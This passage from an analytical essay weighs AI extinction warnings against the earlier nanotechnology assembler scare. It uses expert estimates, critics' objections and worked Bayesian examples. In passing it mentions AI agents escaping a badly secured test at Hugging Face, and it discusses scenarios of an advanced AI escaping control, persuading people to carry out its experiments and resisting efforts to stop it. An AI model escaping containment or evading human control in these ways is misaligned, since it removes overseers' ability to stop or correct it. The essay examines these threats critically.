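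Leading AI researchers share the concern. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent and warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Yoshua Bengio also takes the danger seriously. It is hard to name a chemist of similar standing who was warning about assemblers in 2003. Joy was a computer scientist, and Drexler's most eminent supporter, Minsky, worked on AI.

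Such researchers know how these systems work, but their numerical estimates deserve less trust than their general concern. Hinton's estimate is a judgement rather than the output of a tested model, and expertise in neural networks does not extend to how governments or armies would respond. Company insiders also have mixed motives. Meta's chief AI officer has warned that people could lose control of superintelligence, but such a warning also advertises how powerful a company's products may become.

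Funding is the other large difference. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* puts total NNI funding since 2001 at a little over $45 billion and estimates that investment in AI, most of it private, is at least ten times larger. Hardly any of the NNI's money went to Drexler's machines, so the funding gap between AI and molecular nanotechnology is far wider. If more capable AI systems are possible, this much investment makes it likely that somebody will build them soon. Investors can be wrong, though, and their spending is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

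The essay also argues that nanotechnology could lose its glamorous image without much damage, because its useful work on screens, vaccines and chips never depended on tiny robots. It argues that this would be harder for AI, because the claim to build thinking machines is part of the field's name and its products. This is a good point about investors, but it matters less for safety, because an AI system could still break into a computer if people stopped calling it intelligent.

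### What still resembles 2003

The most serious claims about AI still concern systems that nobody has built. Proto Thema's *Μπορεί η Tεχνητή Nοημοσύνη να αφανίσει την ανθρωπότητα;*, a Greek report on a CNN analysis, describes critics who say forecasts of extinction rest on assumptions about technologies that do not exist yet. One of them is Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology. He compares making a biological weapon to building with Lego without instructions. The pieces don't join by themselves, he says, and the work needs great precision and special conditions.

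Xing's objection resembles the experimenters' doubts about assemblers. It is a good objection to the idea of a quick, secret attack by a system no cleverer than today's. But the worry in the same report is about a much more advanced system that would persuade people to run its experiments. Neither Xing nor anyone else can know from experience how well such a system would do.

Self-replication has also returned in arguments about AI risk. Nate Soares says in the report that the turning point would come when an AI can build its own factories, power supplies and machines. He argues that robots that build the means of making more robots would amount to a new mechanical form of life. This is a large-scale version of the replicator Drexler described in 1986. It is much easier to believe because it needs no new chemistry, but it still requires automated mines, chip plants and power stations, which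 nobody has run without people.

Extrapolation is also disputed. Drexler's doubling arithmetic was correct, but it assumed a machine that nobody had built. People now extrapolate AI progress in a similar way, but from measurements of real systems. That is a great improvement, though no measurement shows where a curve will bend. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that no realistic understanding of the technology supports the idea that AI is approaching a sharp transition to runaway superintelligence.

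The article suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and seeing how much more plausible the sentence becomes. This is a weak test because an AI might both help design vaccines and escape control, just as nuclear physics produced both power stations and bombs. The article's doubt about a sudden transition is more serious, because the companies' figures on how much code AI writes do not measure how far AI can improve AI without help.

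The letters of 2003 mixed up separate questions, and people make a similar mistake about AI. Some people sometimes cite the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that AI could take over the world, although it showed only that AI agents can get out of a badly secured test. Others treat doubts about extinction as a reason to ignore break-ins. Each question about AI needs its own evidence. At present there is a great deal of evidence about what systems can do, some about whether they stay within their instructions, and very little about whether they could defeat a determined effort to stop them.

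### What the absence of assemblers shows

A reader of Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress, wrote that if nanotechnology "made physical sense", someone would have built assemblers by now. The lack of assemblers is some evidence that they aren't feasible, but how strong it is depends on how hard people tried to build them. The following numbers are invented to show the reasoning.

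Let *p* be the probability you gave to assemblers being feasible before you knew whether anyone would build one. Let *m* be the chance that they would still be missing today even if they are feasible. If they are infeasible, they are certain to be missing. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that they are feasible, given that they are missing, is

(*p* × *m*) / (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*)

With even odds that an assembler is feasible, *p* is 50 per cent. If hardly anyone funded the work, a feasible assembler would probably still be unbuilt, say 90 per cent of the time. The lack of an assembler then lowers the probability that one is feasible to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5), or 47 per cent. If governments had funded the work generously, a feasible assembler might still be unbuilt only 30 per cent of the time, and the same calculation gives 23 per cent.

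| Assumed effort | Chance a feasible assembler would still be missing | Belief in feasibility, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Barely funded | 90% | 47% |
| Moderate effort in several countries | 60% | 38% |
| Well funded | 30% | 23% |
| So much effort that success was almost certain | 5% | 5% |

The reader's conclusion holds only if the history resembles the last row, but the history fits the first row much better because so little money went to this work. Someone who accepts Richard Jones's point that other countries were free to try might choose the second row. In either case, the absence of assemblers is a modest reason to doubt that they are feasible. It is a much stronger reason to doubt the forecasters who gave dates, since they predicted that assemblers would arrive under the conditions that actually held.

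The history of AI shows how the reader's inference can go wrong. In 2000, 44 years after the Dartmouth College workshop that gave the field its name, AI had attracted far more money than assemblers ever did, but no machine could hold a conversation or write a useful program on request. Language models could do both two decades later, yet an observer in 2000 could have argued that if thinking machines made sense, someone would already have built one.

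Similar reasoning applies to catastrophes that have not happened. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI as popular predictions of doom, and remarks that civilisation is still here. But suppose five such dangers each had a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation. The chance of surviving all five would be 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, so survival would be the more likely outcome even if every warning was justified. No one would be left to observe the other outcome. The article also accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning and that people should judge it separately.

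Humanity's survival so far is evidence against predictions that disaster was certain or would come by a date now past, such as Yudkowsky's prediction of war by 2015. It provides almost no evidence about a danger that people expect only from systems more capable than today's.

### One case, chosen afterwards

Even a perfect account of the nanotechnology dispute would describe a single case, and people picked it after they knew how it had gone. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that nine in ten speculative fears of this kind prove false and that only half do. If a fear picked at random turns out to be false, the probability of the first view rises from 50 per cent to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or 64 per cent, which still leaves plenty of doubt. If a sceptic instead searched the past for a fear that proved false, the probability stays at 50 per cent, because the sceptic would have found one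 on either view.

Other people can just as easily find precedents that suit their views. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs. His case supports distrust of eminent sceptics much better than Smalley's does. In the 1970s biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments for fear of creating dangerous organisms, and relaxed the rules when the work proved safe. People who expect fears to fade can cite this, although the biologists who raised the alarm were doing the experiments themselves.

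A fair sample would need a rule for choosing cases before anyone looked at the outcomes, such as including every technological danger that a scientific academy had examined before 1990. Snodin and Kinniment came closer to this than most, but even they could find only two failures. Nobody yet knows whether nanotechnology was a false alarm. Fear of gray goo has faded, but the weapons that worried Drexler more depend on factories that might yet prove possible, and counting the case as a false alarm assumes that those factories won't.
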